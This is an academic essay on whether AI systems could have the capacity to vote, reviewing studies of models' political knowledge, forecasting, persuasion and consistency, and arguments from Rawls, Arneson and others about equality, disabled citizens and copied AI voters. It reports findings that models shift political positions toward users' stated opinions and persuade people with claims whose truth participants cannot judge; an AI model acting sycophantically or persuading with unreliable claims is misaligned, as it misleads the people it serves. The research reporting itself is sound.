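In *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease*, Appelbaum, Bonnie and Karlawish defend their voting-capacity interview by noting that its questions follow the court's criteria and that scores fell as dementia became more severe. The second reason has no equivalent for an AI model, because there is no scale of impairment to compare its scores against.

A short interview works for people because someone who has one of the relevant abilities usually has the others, so the interviewer can check one and infer the rest. A woman who can say that officials will count the votes usually also knows when an election is happening, recognises a ballot paper and understands that the winner may change her taxes. A model could have learned to say that officials will count the votes without having the other abilities. The scoring guide may also have been in its training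 data, since the journal put it online with the perfect answers included.

A model's answers are not meaningless. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, in the psychologist's sense of an underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the question, and a model may fail one because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability. The book warns against reading human traits into a model's output too easily, but also against dismissing an ability because the machine does not have it in a human way or does not meet a standard that people would not meet either.

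A better test would use elections that nobody has written about. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers give a model a voting rule, a set of options, a ranking of those options to treat as its own preferences, and everyone else's ballots. They compare the model's ballot with the best one a computer can find. Sometimes the best ballot is for the model's second choice, because its first choice cannot win and a vote for the second would stop the worst option from winning. A model that voted well reliably under unfamiliar rules would show a much better grasp of what a vote does than one that only said votes are counted, though many citizens would probably do badly on this test. Because the researchers supply the preferences, the test cannot show whether a model has political views of its own.

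### Political knowledge

Factual knowledge is the easiest part of political competence to test. Studies of politics in language models have mostly measured which side the models favour. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which concerns models for the German public sector, distinguishes this leaning from what the models know. Researchers give a model a policy proposal, a party and an election year, and ask what position the party took. The correct answers come from the parties' own replies to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official questionnaire that helps Germans compare parties, for the four federal elections from 2013 to 2025.

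Citizens could take this kind of test too, but no published study seems to compare their political knowledge with that of current models. Models very probably know more than the average voter, since few people could say what position every small party took on every proposal in 2013. It is unknown how much more models know, or whether they also know more about local politics, where they have less text to learn from.

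### Forecasting

Forecasting tests judgment more strictly than factual questions do. The events have not happened yet, so a model cannot look up the answers or have read them during training. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters and the general public. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's questions come partly from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and partly from databases of economic and other statistics.

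In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark. On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

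There are good reasons for caution about these results:

- Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it is right about the date.
- Dominus (2026) notes that entrants receive the current market price with each market question. Of 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, none reliably beat that price. The typical superforecaster did not beat it either, so on these questions parity may partly mean that both sides stay close to the market.
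- In a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, professional forecasters still beat the bots.
- The strongest systems are specialised products that combine several models and search for data, so their success does not show that an ordinary chatbot forecasts as well.

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions, and almost certainly better than most voters, who seldom make explicit forecasts.

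Voters, however, have to judge what would happen if each party won, not just predict which one will win. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess whether they were better or worse than the average smart person.

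*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that language models generally have worse judgment than people because they lack the unspoken knowledge people gain from living. He now thinks this matters less for forecasting than he once did, because a system that can do a week's research in half an hour does not need to rely on a feel for how things usually go. The company's agent, for example, read election results in Amharic to answer one question.

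A system with no experience of life can forecast more accurately than a person, but the same may not be true of voting. A forecast is right or wrong, whereas a voter who has the forecasts must still decide whether lower taxes are worth longer hospital queues. Dahl makes the same point about experts with his example of the wilderness and the miners. ForecastBench scores don't measure how well anyone makes such choices.

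### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first experiment, British participants rated how much they agreed with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics.

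The human persuaders had every encouragement. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion further than any group did:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points out of 100) | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
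| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters who had lost to an AI system were coached by practising against it and seeing what it would have said in their place. The coaching reduced the gap between them and the system but did not close it. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI system gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

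The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. They wrote almost 300 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far it changed people's minds than the number of accurate claims. The participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. After 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect could no longer be detected.

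This is very good evidence that AI systems can produce political arguments that people find convincing, at least in text, but weak evidence that they have political judgment. The systems defended positions that the debaters had picked, and they could presumably have argued the opposite if the researchers had told them to. A barrister can win cases for both the prosecution and the defence, and nobody can infer from her victories who she thinks was guilty. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a system's success at persuading people does not show that its facts are right either.

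### Whether a model keeps to its views

A person who switches from supporting a policy to opposing it when a question is reworded may have no real view about the policy. Researchers have tested language models for similar instability by rewording, translating and repeating questions, and by telling the model what its user thinks.

Models differ in how well their political positions hold up when questions are reworded. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models fairly rarely changed position between rewordings, although five did on some issues. GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 took the same position on every issue. Smaller models do worse. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), only 4 of 13 freely available models passed a test of whether their opinions survived changes of wording. However, *Whose Side Are You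 On?* (2026) found no trend toward greater stability in larger models in three of four model families. It also notes that a model's answers may vary with the question format even if its underlying position is stable.

Language models tend to give similar answers when a question is repeated or reworded. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 20 answers from each of 42 models to each of 30 prompts and to four rewordings of each prompt. On a scale where 1 means that two answers have the same meaning, pairs of answers averaged 0.82 when the wording was the same and 0.78 when it differed. The prompts were not political, however, and two very similar answers can still recommend opposite votes.

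A model's political answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved a model's position on a political compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points, although this did not usually turn left-wing answers into right-wing ones. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models mostly vary less between languages. In Barmettler's Swiss study, consistency across German, French, Italian and Romansh ranged from 50 per cent for Mistral's model to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but a bilingual citizen does not normally change her vote because she read the voting booklet in French.

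Barmettler found a difference between models' political principles and their decisions. On a questionnaire for Swiss election candidates, 66 models came out left of centre. On the referendums, the leading models agreed most often with centre parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Two models voted no on more than 80 per cent of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, which Barmettler interprets as caution about change. The mismatch does not prove that the models have no views, since some people also have left-wing principles and distrust most actual proposals. But a model's answers to a questionnaire are not a sound basis for inferring how it would vote.

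GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss electorate's decisions in 47 of the 48 referendums. However, the model may have recalled the results instead of forming its own judgments, because most of the results were public before its release and each question included the date of the vote.

User pressure has mixed effects on models' political positions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that most models shifted towards the user's stated opinion. Meta's Llama 3.3 shifted most in response to opinions but was among the least affected by being told the user's political identity. Kimi K2.5 moved the other way, leaning left when the user leaned right. Barmettler cites work in which models kept their original position on up to 95 per cent of topics when someone argued against it. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), some researchers call such shifts sycophancy,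 while others call them steerability and treat them as something to measure and use. Such adaptation may be useful in an assistant, but a voter who agrees with whoever spoke to her last is not exercising independent judgment.

Human voters are not very consistent either. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many Americans gave different answers when asked the same policy question two years apart. On some issues the changes looked almost random. Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions caused much of this instability. Nobody proposed taking the vote away from people whose answers changed. The best current models are probably at least as consistent across rewordings of a question as many citizens are over time, but these are different kinds of consistency, and no study discussed here measured both.

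Consistency is a poor test of whether someone has a political judgment, because people with inconsistent views can still vote, and a printed manifesto gives the same answer every time without judging anything. The best models have a stable tendency to favour some policies on many issues, but the evidence can't show whether they arrived at that tendency by weighing reasons or absorbed it from their training.

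### Why silence shows little

A model that will not say which candidate it prefers may be unable to form a preference, or its developer may have trained it not to state one. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they try to keep their models from taking sides on contested political questions. This is sensible for products whose millions of users have different politics, but it makes refusals hard to interpret.

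Some refusals clearly have nothing to do with ability. Barmettler cites a study in which Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, models refused only when they had to pick from a list of answers, and never when researchers asked about the same issues in other ways. Removing the list would not give a system the ability to form a political opinion.

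Civil servants and judges also often decline to discuss their politics, but people assume that they have political opinions and vote on them in private. A model casts no private vote, and if its training stops it from expressing a preference in any setting, it may have no preference left. An outsider cannot tell whether it is hiding a judgment or never formed one. The case of Emma, whose maker removed the beliefs that customers might dislike, raises a similar difficulty.

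### Whose judgment it would be

A psychiatrist who interviews a patient in October about their capacity to vote is interviewing the same person who will vote in November. If an examiner put the same questions to a language model, it would be less clear who or what she was interviewing.

Political judgments might belong to the model itself, the product of training that all its copies share. Knowledge and forecasting skill belong most naturally to the model, since every copy has them. But the model can produce almost any political position on request. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that when models were told to answer as a left-wing libertarian, their answers landed in roughly that part of the political compass in every language tested. The position a model takes without such instructions is only its default. Defaults may not differ much between companies. In Barmettler's study, leading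 models from different families agreed with one another on 92 per cent of the questionnaire on average, while politicians from the same party agreed on 89 per cent.

A second possibility is that the political judgments belong to a running copy of the model, since the copy reads the descriptions of the candidates and picks one. A copy may also change its answer when a user argues with it, so two copies of one model could end up with opposite views. But a copy usually lasts for only one conversation or task, and unless the developer has given it some form of memory, it could not remember its choice a month later.

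The third candidate is the persona that a company or user assigns. A persona can hold definite political views across many conversations, and it is the closest of the three to what people picture when they imagine an AI voter. But it is the weakest candidate for having a judgment of its own, because somebody else wrote its opinions.

None of the three both lasts from one election to the next and makes political choices that no one else has specified. Future systems might do both if developers built agents that kept their memories for years and used them to revise their opinions. Until then, an examiner who passed an AI system would have to say which of the three had passed.

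### The four senses of capacity

The evidence bears very differently on the four abilities that the word "capacity" can refer to:

- **Interests.** None of these studies bears on whether an AI system can be harmed or benefited. A system without any experiences could produce every result in them.
- **Political capacity.** Current models can almost certainly explain what a vote is and how it works, and most of those that researchers have tested will choose between options when asked. They can therefore do nearly everything that the Maine court required of a citizen. Whether the choice expresses a judgment of the system's own remains open, because it depends so much on training, instructions and, for some models, language.
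- **Franchise capacity.** There is no evidence that any AI system values being a voter. A model can say that it wants to vote, but it would say so just as fluently if it had been trained to and wanted nothing.
- **Political competence.** AI systems are about as good as expert human forecasters on ordinary questions and probably worse than the best of them at predicting what a policy would cause. They very likely know more political facts than most citizens, although nobody seems to have measured this. Nothing in this evidence shows that they are better at deciding which outcomes matter most.

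## What follows if AI systems pass a test that many citizens fail

Anyone who thinks that capacity entitles people to vote has to explain why citizens who know very little about elections may vote, while a language model that can explain elections well may not. The challenge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Political capacity, and nothing else, earns a citizen the vote.
2. This AI system has at least as much political capacity as some citizens who have the vote.
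3. A state must treat like cases alike.
4. Therefore the state must either give the system a vote or take the vote away from those citizens.

This is the consistency argument. A campaigner for AI voting would treat its conclusion as a reason to admit the system, while someone who finds both options unacceptable would infer that one of its premises is false.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, but it establishes very little by itself. Rawls (1999) points out in *A Theory of Justice* that a rule of treating similar cases similarly does not restrict the grounds people may give for treating others unequally, so even a slave or caste system could satisfy it. The rule has no consequences until people agree on which similarities matter. Premise 1 makes capacity the only similarity that matters.

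### A town of 100 adults

Suppose a town has 100 adults, all of whom can vote. The council asks each one the three questions that researchers drew from the Maine court's standard, scores the answers out of six, and sets a pass mark of five. Eighty score six, eight score five and twelve score less. Seven of the twelve have dementia or an intellectual disability. The other five have no diagnosis but have never paid attention to elections. An AI system that answers residents' letters for the council takes the same test and scores six.

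The council has four ways out:

| Way out | Adults who vote | Does the system vote? | Response to premise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 88 | Yes | Accepts it |
| Drop the capacity requirement | 100, and perhaps children | Only if it meets whatever condition replaces capacity | Denies that capacity is necessary |
| Require interests as well as capacity | 88 with a test, 100 without | Only if things can be good or bad for it | Denies that capacity is enough |
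| Keep membership human | 88 with a test, 100 without | No | Denies that capacity is enough in a being that is not human |

None of the four responses requires denying that a state must treat like cases alike. Testing everyone is compatible with all three premises, and the other three responses reject premise 1.

Taking the vote from the twelve would not keep the system out, so the argument does not force a choice between them. The system would still have at least as much capacity as each of the 88 remaining voters, and its supporters could repeat the argument. If the council raised the pass mark to six, another eight adults would lose the vote and the system would still pass. Any pass mark high enough to exclude a system with the top score would exclude everybody.

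Testing everyone therefore produces an electorate of 88 people and one machine. The twelve people who fail would still live under the council's decisions about buses and care homes but would lose their say in them. The five of them without a diagnosis would keep the vote in any existing democracy. The machine the town gains as a voter may have no stake in anything the town decides.

**Dropping the capacity requirement** protects all twelve, but the council then needs another reason for excluding children. The best available reason is the one defenders of the voting age give, that a child's exclusion is temporary. The council also needs a new criterion to replace capacity. If the criterion is having interests, the system's test score becomes irrelevant. If it is being subject to the town's rules, a loose reading might admit the system without any test.

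Requiring interests as well as capacity most clearly explains how the system differs from the twelve citizens. Closing the care home would make some of them miserable, while a machine without feelings would lose nothing. But the twelve would still fail the capacity requirement, so a council that strictly applied both requirements would still disenfranchise them. To let them keep the vote, it would need a further rule, such as a presumption that every adult has capacity. It would also need to know whether the system has feelings, which nobody can currently establish.

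**Keeping membership human** is by far the easiest rule to apply. But like any kind-based argument, it has to explain why being human should matter in itself. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines aliens that look like green slime but are like us in every morally relevant respect. He thinks it would be unjustified to deny them respectful treatment because of their species. A humans-only rule would bar them from voting in any town they settled in, and would also bar Emma, the emulated human mind. The rule gives the right result for a machine that feels nothing, but being non-human is probably not what makes that result right.

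The third option seems the best of the four if the council combines it with a presumption that adults are capable. All 100 adults keep the vote, and the system has to meet a requirement that is relevant to why anyone should have one.

### Why a better score does not earn a bigger vote

Suppose the council admits the system, and its supporters then propose giving it ten votes because it reads every planning document and forecasts better than any resident. The usual reply comes from Rawls's account of equality.

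Rawls holds that people are owed equal basic rights if they are capable of having a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. Some people have a much greater capacity for a sense of justice than others, which seems to make it a poor basis for equality. Rawls answers with the example of points inside a unit circle. Some are much nearer the edge than others, but all are equally inside, so he calls being inside the circle a range property.

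Rawls treats any capacity for justice above the minimum as a natural asset like other talents. It may make someone a good judge, and she may then have the benefits that properly go with the office, but it doesn't increase her basic rights. By the same reasoning, a system with excellent judgment might be a good adviser to the council, but it would have no more votes than anyone else.

The range property does not exclude the system, though. Whether a point is inside the circle depends only on its position, so if the system meets the minimum, it is as much inside as any resident. Someone who uses the range property to argue against giving the system ten votes cannot use it to argue against giving it one vote.

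The system passes the Maine questions more clearly than it meets Rawls's minimum. Rawls describes a conception of one's good as a rational plan of life, and a machine for which nothing is good or bad has no good of its own to plan for. Someone who thinks any settled set of goals amounts to such a conception would disagree.

The twelve are better placed under Rawls's theory than their scores suggest. He claims that meeting the minimum is sufficient for equal rights and leaves open whether it is necessary. The potential for the capacity also counts, even if undeveloped, so infants qualify, and he thinks that people who have temporarily lost the capacity can be regarded similarly. He admits that people who lack it more or less permanently "may present a difficulty", which he does not examine. Some of the seven with dementia or an intellectual disability may be among them.

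Arneson objects that Rawls gives no plausible reason for ignoring differences above the minimum. He raises the same worry about the Kantian view that the capacity for rational agency gives all who have it equal status. He compares that view to a theory on which being tall is better than being short and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height gives people status, it is hard to see why someone seven feet tall should not outrank someone who barely qualifies. Arneson adds that Rawls never specifies the minimum, and that any choice of one seems arbitrary. Replacing the minimum with a wide band in which people's status is uncertain does not help, because the edges of the band would be arbitrary too.

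Rawls has a partial answer. He suspects people expect unequal abilities to justify unequal rights because they assume rights exist to maximise something, such as total satisfaction. His own theory doesn't aim to maximise anything, so it doesn't require us to look for differences that would affect the total. This answer will not persuade anyone who, like Brennan, values the vote as a means to good government, since better voters might produce better government. It is more persuasive if the vote is a way of recognising people as equals.

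In 2011 the political philosopher Ian Carter gave a more direct reason for ignoring the differences. He argued that respecting people means treating them as opaque, which he understood as declining to examine their abilities beyond a certain point. On this view, a state that ranked its citizens by reasoning ability would wrong them even if the ranking was accurate. Carter defends the idea further in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021). He accepts that people's abilities differ, but argues that societies construct political status and ought to attach it to the range property, not directly to the underlying abilities. *The Problem of Basic Equality* rejects this whole approach, arguing that its supporters confuse two all-or-nothing properties that can be defined from the same scale.

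Carter's reason for treating someone as opaque applies much better to citizens than to AI systems. Developers and regulators have to keep examining what a system can do, partly to find out whether it is dangerous. If officials had to stop looking once it passed the test, they would not know whether an update had changed it, and they would give up much of the supervision that makes it safe to use.

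Another response to Arneson is to base equality on a feature that has no degrees. Harry Frankfurt proposed that what distinguishes persons is that they care which of their desires moves them to act, as a smoker may want to act on her wish to quit rather than her craving. Arneson imagines deer that, when in heat, feel a moment's revulsion at their ordinary desire to graze and want it to stop, which would not make them persons. He also imagines beings on another planet who reason carefully and almost always do what they judge best, so they have no occasion to wish for different desires. He thinks we should probably count them as full moral agents. A feature without degrees gives a sharp line, but that line can still include or exclude the wrong beings. Frankfurt's feature would also be no easier to test for in an AI system, because a language model can readily write that it wishes it had different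 desires.

### The presumption that adults are capable

Defenders of current practice can reply that no democratic council would hold the test in the example. The law presumes that adults are able to vote, so the five residents without a diagnosis would never be tested, and in a growing number of countries neither would the other seven.

The presumption is a choice about which mistakes to risk. Suppose two of the twelve failed the test only because they are hard of hearing and misunderstood the questions. Testing would take the vote from these two capable people to exclude ten who lack capacity, while presuming capacity would let the ten vote and wrong nobody. The presumption is the better policy if wrongly excluding one capable citizen is more than five times as bad as letting one incapable citizen vote. That seems easy to accept, since a single incapable voter does no noticeable harm and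 exclusion can hurt a great deal.

Rawls gives a related reason. He thinks that even if capacity were necessary for equal justice, withholding justice for lack of it would be unwise in practice, because the risk to just institutions would be too great. He also assumes that the overwhelming majority of people have the capacity and that no race or recognised group lacks it. If he is right, the presumption is rarely wrong.

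Neither reason applies to AI systems. They have no comparable record of political judgment, and wrongly admitting one system might mean admitting thousands of copies that vote the same way. It is therefore reasonable to require an AI system to prove its political capacity, even though the law presumes that adults have it.

But the system in the town has passed the test. Many countries require immigrants to pass a citizenship test that native-born citizens don't have to take, and this difference is tolerable partly because immigrants who pass can become citizens. If the council would refuse a machine a vote whatever its result, lack of capacity is not its real reason. The presumption explains why the twelve keep their votes, but not why the system gets none.

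A defender can also deny premise 2, since a language model may have learned to explain voting without having the other abilities that voting requires. This is a good reply on current evidence, but better evidence could overturn it. For example, a future system might vote sensibly under rules it had never encountered, and keep to the same judgments for years without its developer having chosen them.

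Opponents of votes for women also presumed that women were incapable, and many would not have accepted any proof to the contrary. Legislators who do not presume that AI systems are capable can avoid this mistake by stating in advance what proof they would accept. If no proof would change their minds, they should give their real reason for excluding the systems. Someone who thinks an AI system has no interests, for example, should say so, because its test score is irrelevant to that objection.

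### The danger to citizens with disabilities

Either side in the dispute over AI voting could cause the twelve to lose their votes. Suppose opponents persuade the council to replace the test with a twenty-question exam. The system answers nineteen questions correctly, and only three adults answer all twenty. To keep the system out, the council would have to require a perfect score, which would take the vote from 97 residents.

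No council would go that far, but it might look for questions that are hard for machines. It could require quick answers face to face, or ask applicants to describe how the result would affect their own lives. These would also be hard for some people with autism, depression or impaired speech. Websites have had the same problem on a smaller scale. The distorted-letter puzzles they used to keep out software also kept out blind people.

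The other danger comes from people who want AI systems to vote. A campaigner who says that a system understands elections better than a woman with dementia may only mean to help the system, but the audience may start to wonder why the woman has a vote. Under the consistency argument, either AI systems that pass the test get the vote or citizens who fail it lose theirs, and people who refuse to consider votes for machines are left with excluding citizens.

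A law that let AI systems vote if they passed a test could do harm even if it took the vote from no citizen. It would write into law the idea that the right to vote depends on capacity, and a judge deciding whether someone under guardianship may vote could cite it. No legislature has passed such a law, so this is speculation. But France, Spain and Slovenia only recently stopped courts from removing people's votes for incapacity, and such a law would give opponents of those reforms a new argument.

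The twelve would fare worse under David Gauthier's contractarian theory, in which moral rules are the constraints that self-interested people would find it rational to accept. Arneson notes that this theory does not have to explain why people are equal, because equality is not part of it. Beings who can make no credible threats or useful offers receive little or no consideration. An AI system that ran half the town's businesses could bargain for a great deal, while a resident with advanced dementia could bargain for nothing. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that using bargaining to weigh the preferences of different minds comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right.

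The safest course is for the law to treat citizens' right to vote and the inclusion of AI systems as separate questions. A statute could give every adult citizen the vote without mentioning capacity, and any rule about AI systems could rest on a different ground, such as whether they have interests. Mráz's answer to his own puzzle supports this separation. He holds that equality requires a vote for every adult, whatever her cognitive abilities, so on his view evidence that a machine scores higher than a citizen has no bearing on her right to vote.

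### How many votes one pass is worth

Suppose that the council accepts the consistency argument in full and gives the system one vote. Its owner then starts 149 more copies. Each copy is identical to the original and would score six, so consistency seems to require giving every copy a vote too. If all 100 adults have kept their votes, the system and its copies cast 150 of the 250 votes, or 60 per cent.

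A capacity test cannot settle how many AI systems to count, because it measures an ability and not how many beings have it. Officials have never needed a theory for counting human voters, since each has one body and can register once. Treating capacity as a range property, which everyone within the range has equally, does not help either, because it does not limit how many can qualify. The unit circle, for example, contains infinitely many points, all equally inside it.

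Shulman and Bostrom think it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel shows why the answer is likely to change over time, using the example of Shriya, an AI person who duplicates herself. Shriya-1 works as a scientist while Shriya-2 stays at home with their newborn. They are almost identical on the first day, but after some years they have different memories, habits and values, and there is no obvious day on which they should start to have two votes instead of one.

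Schwitzgebel also imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. He considers several remedies:

- **A waiting period.** Eighteen years seems excessive for minds that are already mature. Seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, would prevent last-minute copying but could still cause political chaos after a few elections.
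- **A limit on copying.** If each AI person could duplicate only once a year, the population could still double every year, which is about a thousandfold increase in a decade.
- **Votes in proportion to speed.** A copy running at a tenth of human speed would have a tenth as many thoughts and feelings in a year, so perhaps it should have a tenth of a vote.

In the town, if one system and all its copies each duplicated once a year, there would be 64 systems after six years and 128 after seven, more than the 100 adults. A seven-year waiting period would delay the machine majority until the fourteenth year. Giving faster systems more votes would probably be worse. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, so an owner could gain votes by buying faster hardware, while even fast-thinking people would still have one vote each.

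Another option is to give each model one vote, shared by all its copies. The machines would then have one vote in 101, however many copies the owner started. Sharing a vote would not harm copies without feelings, and this option is the best answer to Robo-Elon as long as nobody has shown that AI systems have interests.

A shared vote is a much worse answer for copies like Shriya-2. With 150 copies, each would have less than a hundredth of a vote, and they would have to settle their disagreements before casting it. Schwitzgebel argues that a duplicate who is stateless and has no vote is not fully the equal of the original, and a tiny fraction of a vote is hardly better. But if each separate person gets a full vote, humans could soon be a small minority in their own town. A reader's *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* gives the choice as either abandoning or modifying democracy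 or letting humans become a tiny electoral minority. A shared vote is one such modification. Whether it is fair depends on whether the copies are separate people with interests of their own, and we might still not know that if all 150 scored six on the test.
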